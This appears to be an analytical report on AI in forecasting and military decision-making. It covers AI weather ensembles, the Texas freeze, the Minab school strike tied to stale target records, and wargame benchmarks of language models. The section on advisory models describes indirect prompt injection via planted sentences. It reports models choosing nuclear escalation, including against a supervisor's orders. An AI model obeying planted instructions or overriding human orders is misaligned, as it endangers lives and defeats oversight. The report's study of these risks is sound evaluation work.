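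The result depends partly on which data the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues used the starting state of HRES, the European Centre's estimate of current conditions. That estimate contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When they used ERA5 instead, most of the AI advantage disappeared, and three days ahead the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records. AI also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. Between 50% and 52% of station records lay above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physical one. Station records are harder to predict because a thermometer measures one spot and the model a whole grid cell, but power lines and substations are also exposed to local conditions.

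Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022, up to ten days ahead. Their score covers both the probability and the size of a record, and penalises both misses and false alarms. Two days ahead, the AI systems improved on the physical ensemble by 18–34% for heat records and 34–41% for cold records. By day ten, the gains shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. Three of the systems also did better than the physical ensemble on wind records, but GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, did 29% worse on them two days ahead.

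These averages can obscure where the improvement comes from. For heat two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record occurred. When a record did occur, its overall error was 3% larger than that of the physical ensemble. Fewer false alarms save operators money, but they do not give better warning of a heatwave that does occur. WeatherNext 2 did better with extreme cold. When the temperature fell below the old record by more than two standard deviations of that month's yearly extremes, its error was about half that of the physical ensemble.

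For heat, only 28 cases lay that far beyond the record, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. The physical ensemble predicted such extremes about eight times too often, whereas Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted too few heat records. The two papers used different grids, reference data and thresholds, and their contrasting results are a reason not to describe either kind of model as simply too cautious or too alarmist.

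Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the original comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. For temperature records two days ahead, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES had smaller errors when measured against its own starting state. For the intensity of wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The claim that AI cannot forecast beyond the historical record is therefore too strong for temperature, but it remains plausible that models that predict single values have a real weakness for wind.

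### What remains untested

Both October papers cover a single year, and neither tests heavy rain or tropical cyclones. Zhang and colleagues left out rain because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable in some regions. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* includes rain and air pressure, but only for models that give single values, and only after correction.

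The evidence is uneven across regions. In the main test by Zhang and colleagues, South America, South-East Asia and Australia had few or no record-breaking events, partly because the test scored forecasts only at certain hours of the day. Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherGen's advantage for heat records was only 1–2% in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes. Most of these studies focus on land, so they are a poor guide to conditions at offshore wind farms.

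The tests also leave out much of what a grid operator needs to know. They cover wind 10 metres above the ground, well below the hub of a large turbine. Van Velthoven and colleagues did not test how well the forecasts predict gusts, how long an extreme lasts, or which places it affects at the same time. Operators need to know how long an extreme will last because fuel runs low over several days, and which places it will affect because a region can import power only if its neighbours have some to spare.

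None of these studies feeds its forecasts into a demand model, so a better temperature score does not show that demand forecasts would improve. Demand also depends on how many homes have air conditioning or electric heating, which changes over the years. Because of warming, hot records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate, so operators need to monitor older models for drift.

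### The Texas freeze of February 2021

The February 2021 freeze in Texas went beyond what planners had assumed, but the resulting blackouts were not an AI failure. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes linked to the blackouts, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had expected winter demand to peak at 57.7 GW in a normal case and 67.2 GW in an extreme one. The official inquiry by FERC and NERC found that winter demand peaked at 69.9 GW in 2021 (Kroposki gives 69 GW), exceeding the extreme case by 2.7 GW, or 4%. The real gap may have been larger, because meters could not measure unmet demand once operators began cutting customers off.

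Unavailable power stations were a much bigger problem. ERCOT had assumed 8.6 GW of outages at thermal and hydroelectric plants, based on averages from the three previous winters. From 15 to 17 February, an average of 34 GW was unavailable. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the second includes wind and solar, but the difference of about 25 GW is more than nine times the error in peak demand. Frozen equipment was the main cause, followed by problems with the natural gas supply. At one point, ERCOT's operators cut 20 GW of demand to prevent cascading outages.

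The weather forecast was good. On 28 January, more than two weeks before the worst cold, ERCOT's meteorologist began warning of temperatures like those of a damaging freeze in 2011. Houston had been colder in 1989, but the demand and the scale of the outages were unprecedented. Of the generating units that failed, 81% did so at temperatures above their stated design minimum, partly because those minimums often did not account for wind and ice, an omission that a better temperature forecast would not have corrected.

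ERCOT had considered extreme demand, plant outages and low wind, but its seasonal assessment had no scenario that combined all three. FERC and NERC calculated that such a scenario would have shown a shortfall of 3.9 GW. That would have been a warning, but 3.9 GW is only about a fifth of the demand that operators had to cut. The scenario's outage figure was an average of three recent winters, and a model trained on those winters would have had no example of what happened in 2021.

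## Outdated target records and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. NPR has confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force, and American target records still listed it as an IRGC site. The strike was a wrong-record failure in which the outdated entry looked ordinary because it had once been correct.

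### How correct processing can select a school

A target record typically holds a site's coordinates, its function and the date of the last review. Software that fuses databases merges the records about each site into one entry, then ranks the entries by how well striking each site would serve the commander's aim. If the aim is to cripple the IRGC's navy, a site recorded as an "IRGC naval facility" should rank high. If that site has since become a school and nobody has updated the record, the software can recommend striking the school even if it matches the records, applies the ranking rule and chooses a suitable weapon correctly.

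Merging can also make a false label look better supported than it is. Suppose a site is equally likely to be military or civilian, and each independent source that calls it military multiplies the odds by 5. Three such sources give odds of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 to 1, or about 99%. If all three copied the label from one old entry, the correct odds are only 5 to 1, or 83%. Software that does not track where each source got its information will calculate the higher figure.

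An accuracy test will miss outdated records if its test oracle (the means of deciding whether an output is correct) relies on the same database as the software. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records are out of date and the software handles all 1,000 as designed. That test would give the software a score of 100%, although a tester who visited every site would find that 2% of the labels are wrong. Improving the model would not correct those labels, because the errors are in the database. Tests of image recognition don't reveal the problem either, since they measure how well a model labels the picture it receives, however old that picture is.

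### How the record went out of date

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, but images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the walls and entrances were completed in about 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Military Times.

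At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the main target database, so the note never reached the people who drew up strike lists. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected the entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

The Decoder traces this to old and disconnected systems. The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which is central to American targeting, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office had already pointed out long-standing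 deficiencies in 2020. The fault therefore predates the military's heavy use of the Maven Smart System.

The Free Press Journal, citing a New York Times report, says that targeting officials relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other published details, because the walls and the football pitch were already there in 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the images were older than reported, or they showed the building and nobody recognised it as a school.

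### From the database to the strike

Staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the target coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to early findings of the military inquiry reported in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that the compound had probably been on a list that the United States compiled over decades.

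Before the war, analysts started updating the records but did not finish. According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary of CNN reporting, they began with mobile and high-threat targets and left fixed sites until later. That order makes sense for keeping coordinates current, because missile launchers move, but a building's function can change while its coordinates remain correct.

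CNN also reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform included alerts to re-verify old records. Three people familiar with the decisions said senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

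Commanders may easily dismiss alerts based only on a record's age. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, so many records may have had such an alert. If 600 of 1,000 records had one and 20 of those 600 were wrong, only one alert in 30 would mark a real error, and a commander in a hurry would learn little from it. But the hurry was partly a choice. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack.

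Officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation say the Minab site was entered into Maven with its old classification and then appeared among the system's recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and check how well the targets served the operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. American and Israeli forces were preparing an overwhelming opening assault, and more than 1,000 Iranian targets were attacked in the first 24 hours.

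Accounts differ on what the AI did. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes the model as a tool for scanning and summarising documents, and says the technology is a long way from making targeting decisions. Neither account establishes that Claude handled the record for the school.

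People had several opportunities to stop the strike. Reviewers would normally have checked the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before it, according to Albergotti's sources. Commanders could also have ordered target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind each target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

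Specialists in preventing civilian harm could have examined the site too. They map the surrounding population, estimate how many civilians are present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Their reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these teams, leaving fewer than 20 people across the Pentagon and reducing Centcom's team from 10 to 1. No team member reviewed the Minab site, which officials blamed on the cuts and on a separate decision to leave the team out of planning. According to Straight Arrow News, ProPublica found that Centcom later refilled a handful of the posts to help with the Iran campaign.

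The cuts left one specialist, who could not realistically review every target. If each review takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets require 500 hours of work. Ten people could finish in 50 hours each, but one person would need more than twelve 40-hour weeks. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

### The number of dead

Published death tolls range from just over 150 to 182. The Minab prosecutor announced the most detailed one on 9 April. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran cited it in September, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites an earlier figure that Iranian authorities gave the New York Times.

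| Origin of the figure | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in KSL | At least 182 (168 children and 14 teachers) | At least 168 |
| Iranian authorities, in Human Rights Watch | At least 175 | No separate figure |
| UN and Iranian officials, in Military Times | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
| Minab prosecutor, in Báo Gia Lai | 156 | 120 pupils |
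| Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |

ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists the 156 dead as 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Drop Site News interviewed teachers, parents and first responders, and also reported at least 156 dead, including 120 children. Human Rights Watch reviewed lists of victims and matched some of the names to details on body bags and caskets.

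Some of the confusion may come from the figure of 168, which Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* uses for all the dead, including teachers and relatives, but state media used for children alone. The itemised count of 156 is therefore the better estimate, although it comes from an Iranian official. By that count, 73 of the 120 pupils killed were boys, although the victims are commonly described as schoolgirls.

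### An investigation without a public report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to officials quoted by Bloomberg. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which also indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency normally examines all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered this stage by early July. An American official told Cohen that a separate, independent investigation was meant to replace it.

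The investigators gave their findings to Centcom in April. The same official said the later delay occurred because the failures went back years and involved many layers, so they needed further examination. Other sources told Cohen that Centcom had restricted the interview material to a handful of officers, although it could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes.

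In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 27 November, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not disclosed its conclusions. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give a congressional committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, and a Senate draft also seeks its release. In late November, negotiators were still working on the combined bill, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

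The reconstruction therefore depends on people who spoke anonymously about a secret inquiry. Most later articles repeat Bloomberg's or CNN's reporting, so they provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests. Outsiders can inspect the satellite images, which support the dates of the walls, and the missile fragments, which support the identification of an American weapon. Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the conflict known to operate Tomahawk cruise missiles. No comparable public evidence supports the claims about what staff believed or what Maven displayed to them.

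The UN mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". This finding concerns a legal duty and doesn't establish how much the software contributed.

### People, databases or software

In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts, who they said had missed changes in satellite images and overlooked public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database. Even a search of Iranian business listings would have found the school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, later said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism.

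Officials involved in the investigation also criticized how Centcom used Maven. They said some staff relied too much on its AI and expected it to flag stale information or contradictions. The officials did not know why staff expected this. Their account has a stronger basis than the early comments by outsiders because the investigators had examined computer logs, communications and targeting records, but nobody has published those records. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, makes such reliance plausible but does not prove that it happened in this case.

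Palantir, Maven's main contractor, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for data quality. They also said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

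These accounts can all be true. Analysts left a false entry in the database, some users assumed that Maven would catch it, and Palantir had not promised that it would. However, CNN reported that at least one part of the targeting system did warn users about old records. It is unclear whether that platform was Maven. Even if it was, an alert about a record's age does not check whether there is a school at the coordinates, and staff who expected such a check may have paid too little attention to the alerts.

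The strike might have happened even without Maven, because the false record predated Centcom's use of the platform and earlier reviews had failed to correct it. But staff who needed hours for each list would have found it harder to prepare so many targets for one day, and the extra hours would have given someone a better chance to look at a recent image. On the available evidence, faster software appears to have contributed by removing time for checks that nobody had automated, rather than through a model misreading its input.

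### Whether AI would have caught the error

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts and could have studied the images more closely or searched the internet. But the AI that Centcom used let the record through, so his claim can apply only to software with the different task of looking for reasons why a target might be wrong.

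Palantir added such a function after the strike. According to a person familiar with the work, Maven now re-examines the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said it had already caught some anomalies. This suggests the check was technically feasible, but the public evidence is one anonymous statement, which includes no counts of errors found, errors missed or false alarms. A fair test would run the new function on the database as it stood in February, mixed with many other records, after removing every later reference to the strike.

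The result would depend on which data the function could access. It would need access to the separate tool to use the analyst's 2019 note, and an image taken after the new walls were built to detect them. A cross-check against public maps, which some targeting experts have proposed, would have had a better chance of catching the error because the school was easy to find online. Comparing old and new satellite images could also have worked. The military already had computer-vision software for this, but Albergotti's sources say that reviewers normally requested it only after they noticed something odd. Reviewers at Minab had little reason to be suspicious because their record was outdated, so the check needed to run automatically on every target.

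The check would also raise false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are out of date, and the check flags 90% of them but also 10% of the 980 up-to-date ones. About one alert in six would be right (18 correct and 98 false), which is much better than the one in 30 in the earlier example. At 20 minutes each, the 116 alerts would take about 39 hours to examine, or half a day for a team of ten and a working week for one person. If commanders skipped half of the alerts at random to save time, the share of outdated targets stopped would fall from 90% to 45%.

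AI could therefore plausibly have prevented the error, but only with current data, a requirement to run the check on every target, and people with the time and authority to act on its alerts. CNN's sources describe a failure at that last step, which better detection alone would not have fixed.

### Testing with records known to be false

Testers could have exposed the weakness before the war by planting known outdated records and counting how many reached the final strike list. They would use a copy of the target database on a system isolated from live operations. They might choose 100 former military sites that are now schools, clinics or homes, confirm their present use, and restore the old military labels in the copy. Ordinary staff would then prepare a strike list to a realistic deadline without knowing which records were false. Testers would store the confirmed facts separately from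 the old labels, so that they did not check the database against itself.

The invented results below compare a process that allows hours for review with one that allows minutes.

| Point in the process | False records left, with hours for review | False records left, with minutes for review |
|---|---|---|
| Entered in the test database | 100 | 100 |
| Ranked among the proposed targets | 60 | 60 |
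| After review of imagery and intelligence | 12 | 45 |
| After legal and civilian-harm review | 3 | 40 |

The ranking software removes 40 records in both versions because those sites matter less to the operation, without detecting that any of them are out of date. The two processes should therefore be compared by the share of the 60 proposed false targets that remain, which is 5% with the slower process and 67% with the faster one. If a real list had 1,000 proposed targets and 20 were out of date, those rates would leave about 1 false target with the slower process and 13 with the faster one. An audit comparing a random sample of real records with current images would show whether 20 is a realistic number.

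If three of 60 false records got through, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%, and if none did, it could still be almost 5%. Testers would also have to include valid targets and count how many the staff wrongly rejected, since a team that rejected everything would let no false record through. They could measure what each safeguard contributes by repeating the exercise with ten people and with one on the civilian-harm team, or with the alerts on and off.

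The planted cases should include some where the only sign of change is a note in a separate system, as at Minab. These cases would test whether information about a change gets from the analyst who notices it to the commander who approves the strike. The test would still miss kinds of change that its designers did not think of, and staff who suspect an exercise may check more carefully than they would on the first day of a war.

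## Language models and agents that advise commanders and operators

Image classifiers and demand models always return a label or a number. A language model, such as the one built into Maven, accepts any text and can produce any text. Staff can ask questions no developer planned for, but nobody can list every possible input or error in advance.

### Why the same question can get different answers

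A language model builds its answer from short pieces of text called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The software then adds that token to the input for the next step.

Suppose a commander asks whether to reinforce a border post, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" a probability of 0.45. If five officers ask the same question separately, the probability that they all get the same answer is

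0.55⁵ + 0.45⁵ ≈ 0.07,

or 7%. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, they all agree about 77% of the time. An officer who asks only once cannot tell these cases apart, because the answer may sound equally firm in both.

Engineers can reduce variation in a model's answers by making the software always choose the most probable token. However, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which answers still varied under settings that users expect to be deterministic. A repeatable answer can also be wrong. When two options are nearly tied, a small change in wording may reverse their order, and everyone who uses the second wording would get the opposite advice.

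*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier evidence of this sensitivity. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that models made different decisions in a military crisis simulation when a prompt was reworded or run again. Touchent (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English.

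False statements are hard to spot because a language model is trained to predict likely text, and a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. A planner who asks for the load limit of a bridge may get a precise figure in tonnes whether or not the model has a source for it. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, that some of these errors are unavoidable. A model performs a limited amount of computation per token, so it cannot solve a problem that needs more computation than the whole answer allows, and will produce a false answer instead. This argument shows that such problems exist, but not how often a commander's question is one of them. It is also weaker when the model passes calculations to ordinary software, although the model must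 still enter the right numbers.

The inputs also include documents that the model retrieves. A model processes instructions and data as the same kind of text, so a sentence hidden in a web page or a captured file can act as a command. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An enemy has to disguise a tank to hide it from a classifier, but may only need to plant a sentence in a file to hide it from a language model that retrieves the file.

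### Wargame experiments

Researchers have studied such models mainly by describing a crisis to them and recording which action they choose, where "choose" means only that the model's output names the action.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models act for invented nations, with options that ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. A separate model described the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models in that study showed significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions remained more common than escalation, but most of the models also took rare violent or nuclear actions. The 2026 paper also summarises a 2025 simulation of 12 newer models, including GPT-4o and o1. In that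 simulation, models launched nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's orders, and models with stronger reasoning were no safer.

Few of these studies compare models with people. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did so in a US–China wargame without nuclear options, and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. However, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) cites a wargame study in which AI did not necessarily lead to escalation.

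That benchmark, which CSIS built with the company Scale AI, used single questions instead of long simulations. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Substituting different countries into these scenarios produced 66,473 questions for seven models. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended less force when they advised China or Russia than when they advised the United States or Britain.

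The 2026 benchmark, by largely the same team, covers nuclear policy. Two specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the country and the added sentences produced 9,514 prompts, and eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the model picked one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The table shows how consistent the models were on the escalation prompts.

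| Model | Same answer in all five runs | Nuclear option in some runs but not others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

On about one prompt in four, the model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. The software shuffled the options each time, so their order, rather than random sampling, may explain part of this variation. But a staff officer would have no more reason to accept a recommendation that depends on the order of a list than one that depends on random sampling.

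The country a model advised affected its share of nuclear choices more than the added sentences did. Averaged over the models, that share was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. The largest increase from adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike was 8 percentage points, for DeepSeek. Jensen and colleagues do not treat the differences between countries as bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ too.

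### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

A single question cannot show how a crisis develops. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns across seven crisis scenarios.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% chance that an "accident" would replace the chosen action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

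At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical (battlefield) nuclear use in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its win rate against other models rose from zero to 75%. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

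The forecasts contained another kind of failure. In one game, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats concealed preparations for a real strategic strike. But Gemini forecast only a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2's side launched full nuclear war that turn. A commander who reads a good discussion of a risk may wrongly assume that the recommendation accounts for it.

### Average escalation and rare extreme choices

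A model can be more restrained than another on average and still give the most dangerous answer more often. Suppose testers score the five options in the nuclear benchmark from 0 for no escalation to 4 for nuclear use. A model that always threatens conventional force averages 1, while a model that chooses no escalation 98% of the time and nuclear use 2% of the time averages 0.08 and looks far safer.

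Gemini's results in that benchmark partly fit this pattern. It chose no escalation in 58% of responses, more than any other model, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9%. Claude never chose nuclear use. GLM had the highest overall share of nuclear choices, 23%, but almost all of these were threats.

The 1.9% could mean that Gemini chose nuclear use almost every time in one or two of the 76 escalation scenarios, or that it had a small chance of doing so in all of them. Testers could find and study the first kind of failure by repeating a few scenarios. The second kind could appear in any scenario, but a single run of that scenario would usually not show it.

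Payne's games show how a choice that is rare per turn can become less rare over a whole crisis. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once in the tournament's roughly 650 actions, or 0.15%. If each side of a game is counted separately, models played 42 whole games, and the choice occurred in 2.4% of them. With so few games, the true per-game rate could be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 13%, even if the games were independent.

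GPT-5.2's side reached full nuclear war twice more. In the main text, Payne attributes both cases to accidents that made already extreme choices worse, but in some footnotes he describes them as GPT-5.2's own choices. If the footnotes are right, the rate per game is 7%. Either way, the evidence that models can choose full nuclear war is much stronger than any estimate of how often they do.

### Why a wargame prompt is not a deployed system

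A military system would have its own instructions, documents, software tools and human reviewers, and its users would mostly ask narrower questions than whether to start a nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues accept that their multiple-choice questions do not approximate real use. When they reran a small sample of prompts with a "none of the above" option, the models picked it in 12 of 64 escalation responses, so the fixed list had sometimes excluded the answer a model would have given. Across all four policy areas, most of the alternatives the models proposed combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

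Payne's game may also have encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. One of the two leaders was described as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same framing, so the framing did not determine the results. This is a good answer to the claim that the models merely acted out a Cold War script, but rules that reward escalation could have made all three models escalate more and still left large differences between them.

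Comparing the two experiments supports the objection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in the benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the tactical threshold in 86% of its appearances in Payne's games. The model versions differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the task matters at least as much as the model. Neither rate can be used as an estimate for a targeting or planning tool.

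However, the objection does not show that deployed systems are safer. Their instructions and reviewers may prevent extreme advice, but longer tasks, enemy deception and real deadlines may cause errors that a short prompt does not. Inconsistency is the finding most likely to apply to deployed systems, because it arises from how the models generate text and appears in many kinds of task. Its size in a given system still has to be measured.

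### How errors build up over many steps

An agent uses a language model repeatedly, and each result becomes part of the input for the next step. For example, an officer might ask an agent for ways to stop an enemy convoy. The agent searches intelligence reports, decides which ones describe the same vehicles, estimates the route, looks up available units, computes travel times and drafts three options.

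If every step succeeds with probability p, the errors are independent and any single error ruins the task, the probability of completing n steps correctly is pⁿ. For 50 steps,

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 and 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If a task has 50 independent steps and fails when any step fails, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes about 61% of its tasks correctly, and one that is 99.9% reliable completes about 95%. To reach 90%, each step has to be about 99.8% reliable.

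An agent's errors are rarely independent. The same model performs most of the steps in a task, so a gap in its training can affect several of them. An early mistake also changes what the agent looks for later. If the agent places a convoy on the wrong road, it will retrieve the wrong bridge data and check the wrong units, and all its later work may be consistent with the mistake.

Suppose each step fails 0.1% of the time in 90% of tasks and 9.1% of the time in the other 10%, which involve unfamiliar situations. The average failure rate per step is still 1%.

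| | Errors spread evenly | Errors concentrated in 10% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average reliability per step | 99% | 99% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 61% | 86% |
| Tasks that fail in two separate attempts | 16% | 10% |
| Failures that a second attempt corrects | 61% | 30% |

An agent whose errors are concentrated in unfamiliar tasks looks better overall than one whose errors are spread across tasks, since most of its tasks contain none. But a second attempt corrects only half as large a share of its failures, because almost every attempt at an unfamiliar task fails. Agreement between two runs is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. Richard and colleagues note that when errors are correlated, testers who treat repeated trials as independent will underestimate their uncertainty.

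The simple formula can also be too pessimistic, because agents sometimes correct their own mistakes when a program fails to run or a later report contradicts an earlier assumption. If an agent notices and repairs 80% of its errors before they affect anything, a 1% error rate per step falls to an effective 0.2%, and the agent completes about 90% of 50-step tasks instead of 61%. Self-correction works best when a mistake has a visible effect. A misspelt database command produces an error message, but an outdated target record like the one at Minab produces a normal-looking result. An agent may also change a right answer to a wrong one after reading an inaccurate document.

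An agent's outputs also vary more between users when it works through a chain of steps. Richard and colleagues describe an illustrative scenario in which two military staffs give a planning agent the same problem and receive different plans at different times, although neither staff has made a mistake. Each plan might be acceptable by itself, but problems arise if the staffs have to coordinate and each assumes that the other is working from the same plan.

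### When memory turns inferences into observations

Many agents keep notes between sessions so that they do not have to start again. In another of these scenarios, an agent maintains a map of ships for a naval task group. When one officer relieves another, the incoming officer inherits the agent's current map, which combines sensor reports with the agent's own inferences and does not distinguish between them.

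Suppose radar detects a ship without identifying it. An agent infers from the ship's speed that it is probably a supply vessel, but leaves out "probably" when it writes the summary for the next watch. The agent then infers from the ship's direction that it is going to meet a submarine, and from that infers where the submarine must be. If each inference has a 70% chance of being right when the previous one is right, the chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or about 34%. The officer sees a submarine's position on the map, although no sensor has detected one.

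Because of the stored conclusion, the agent may then direct aircraft to search near the supposed meeting point and interpret an unclear sonar contact there as confirmation. The contact is new evidence, but the agent gives it more weight because it already expected a submarine. If the agent also counts its old note as a separate source, it makes the same mistake as the database software that counts three copies of one record as independent reports.

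Developers can label each entry in the agent's memory with its source, its time and whether a sensor observed it or the agent inferred it. Every summary has to keep these labels, which is difficult when agents send each other short notes in ordinary language. "Possibly a supply vessel, based on speed" easily becomes "supply vessel". Clearing the memory at the end of each watch would remove old inferences, but also the continuity that makes the agent useful. As the notes accumulate, the agent's behaviour can change without a new software version, which is one of several ways agents break the assumptions behind ordinary testing.

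Richard and colleagues derive these scenarios from the design of such systems and from research in other fields, not from tests of military agents. The scenarios are good reasons to look for the problem, but they don't show how common it is.

### Agent Network

The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, announced a programme of this kind, called Agent Network, on 25 June 2026. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department's chief AI office leads the work with the military commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, a company that makes software for coordinating agents.

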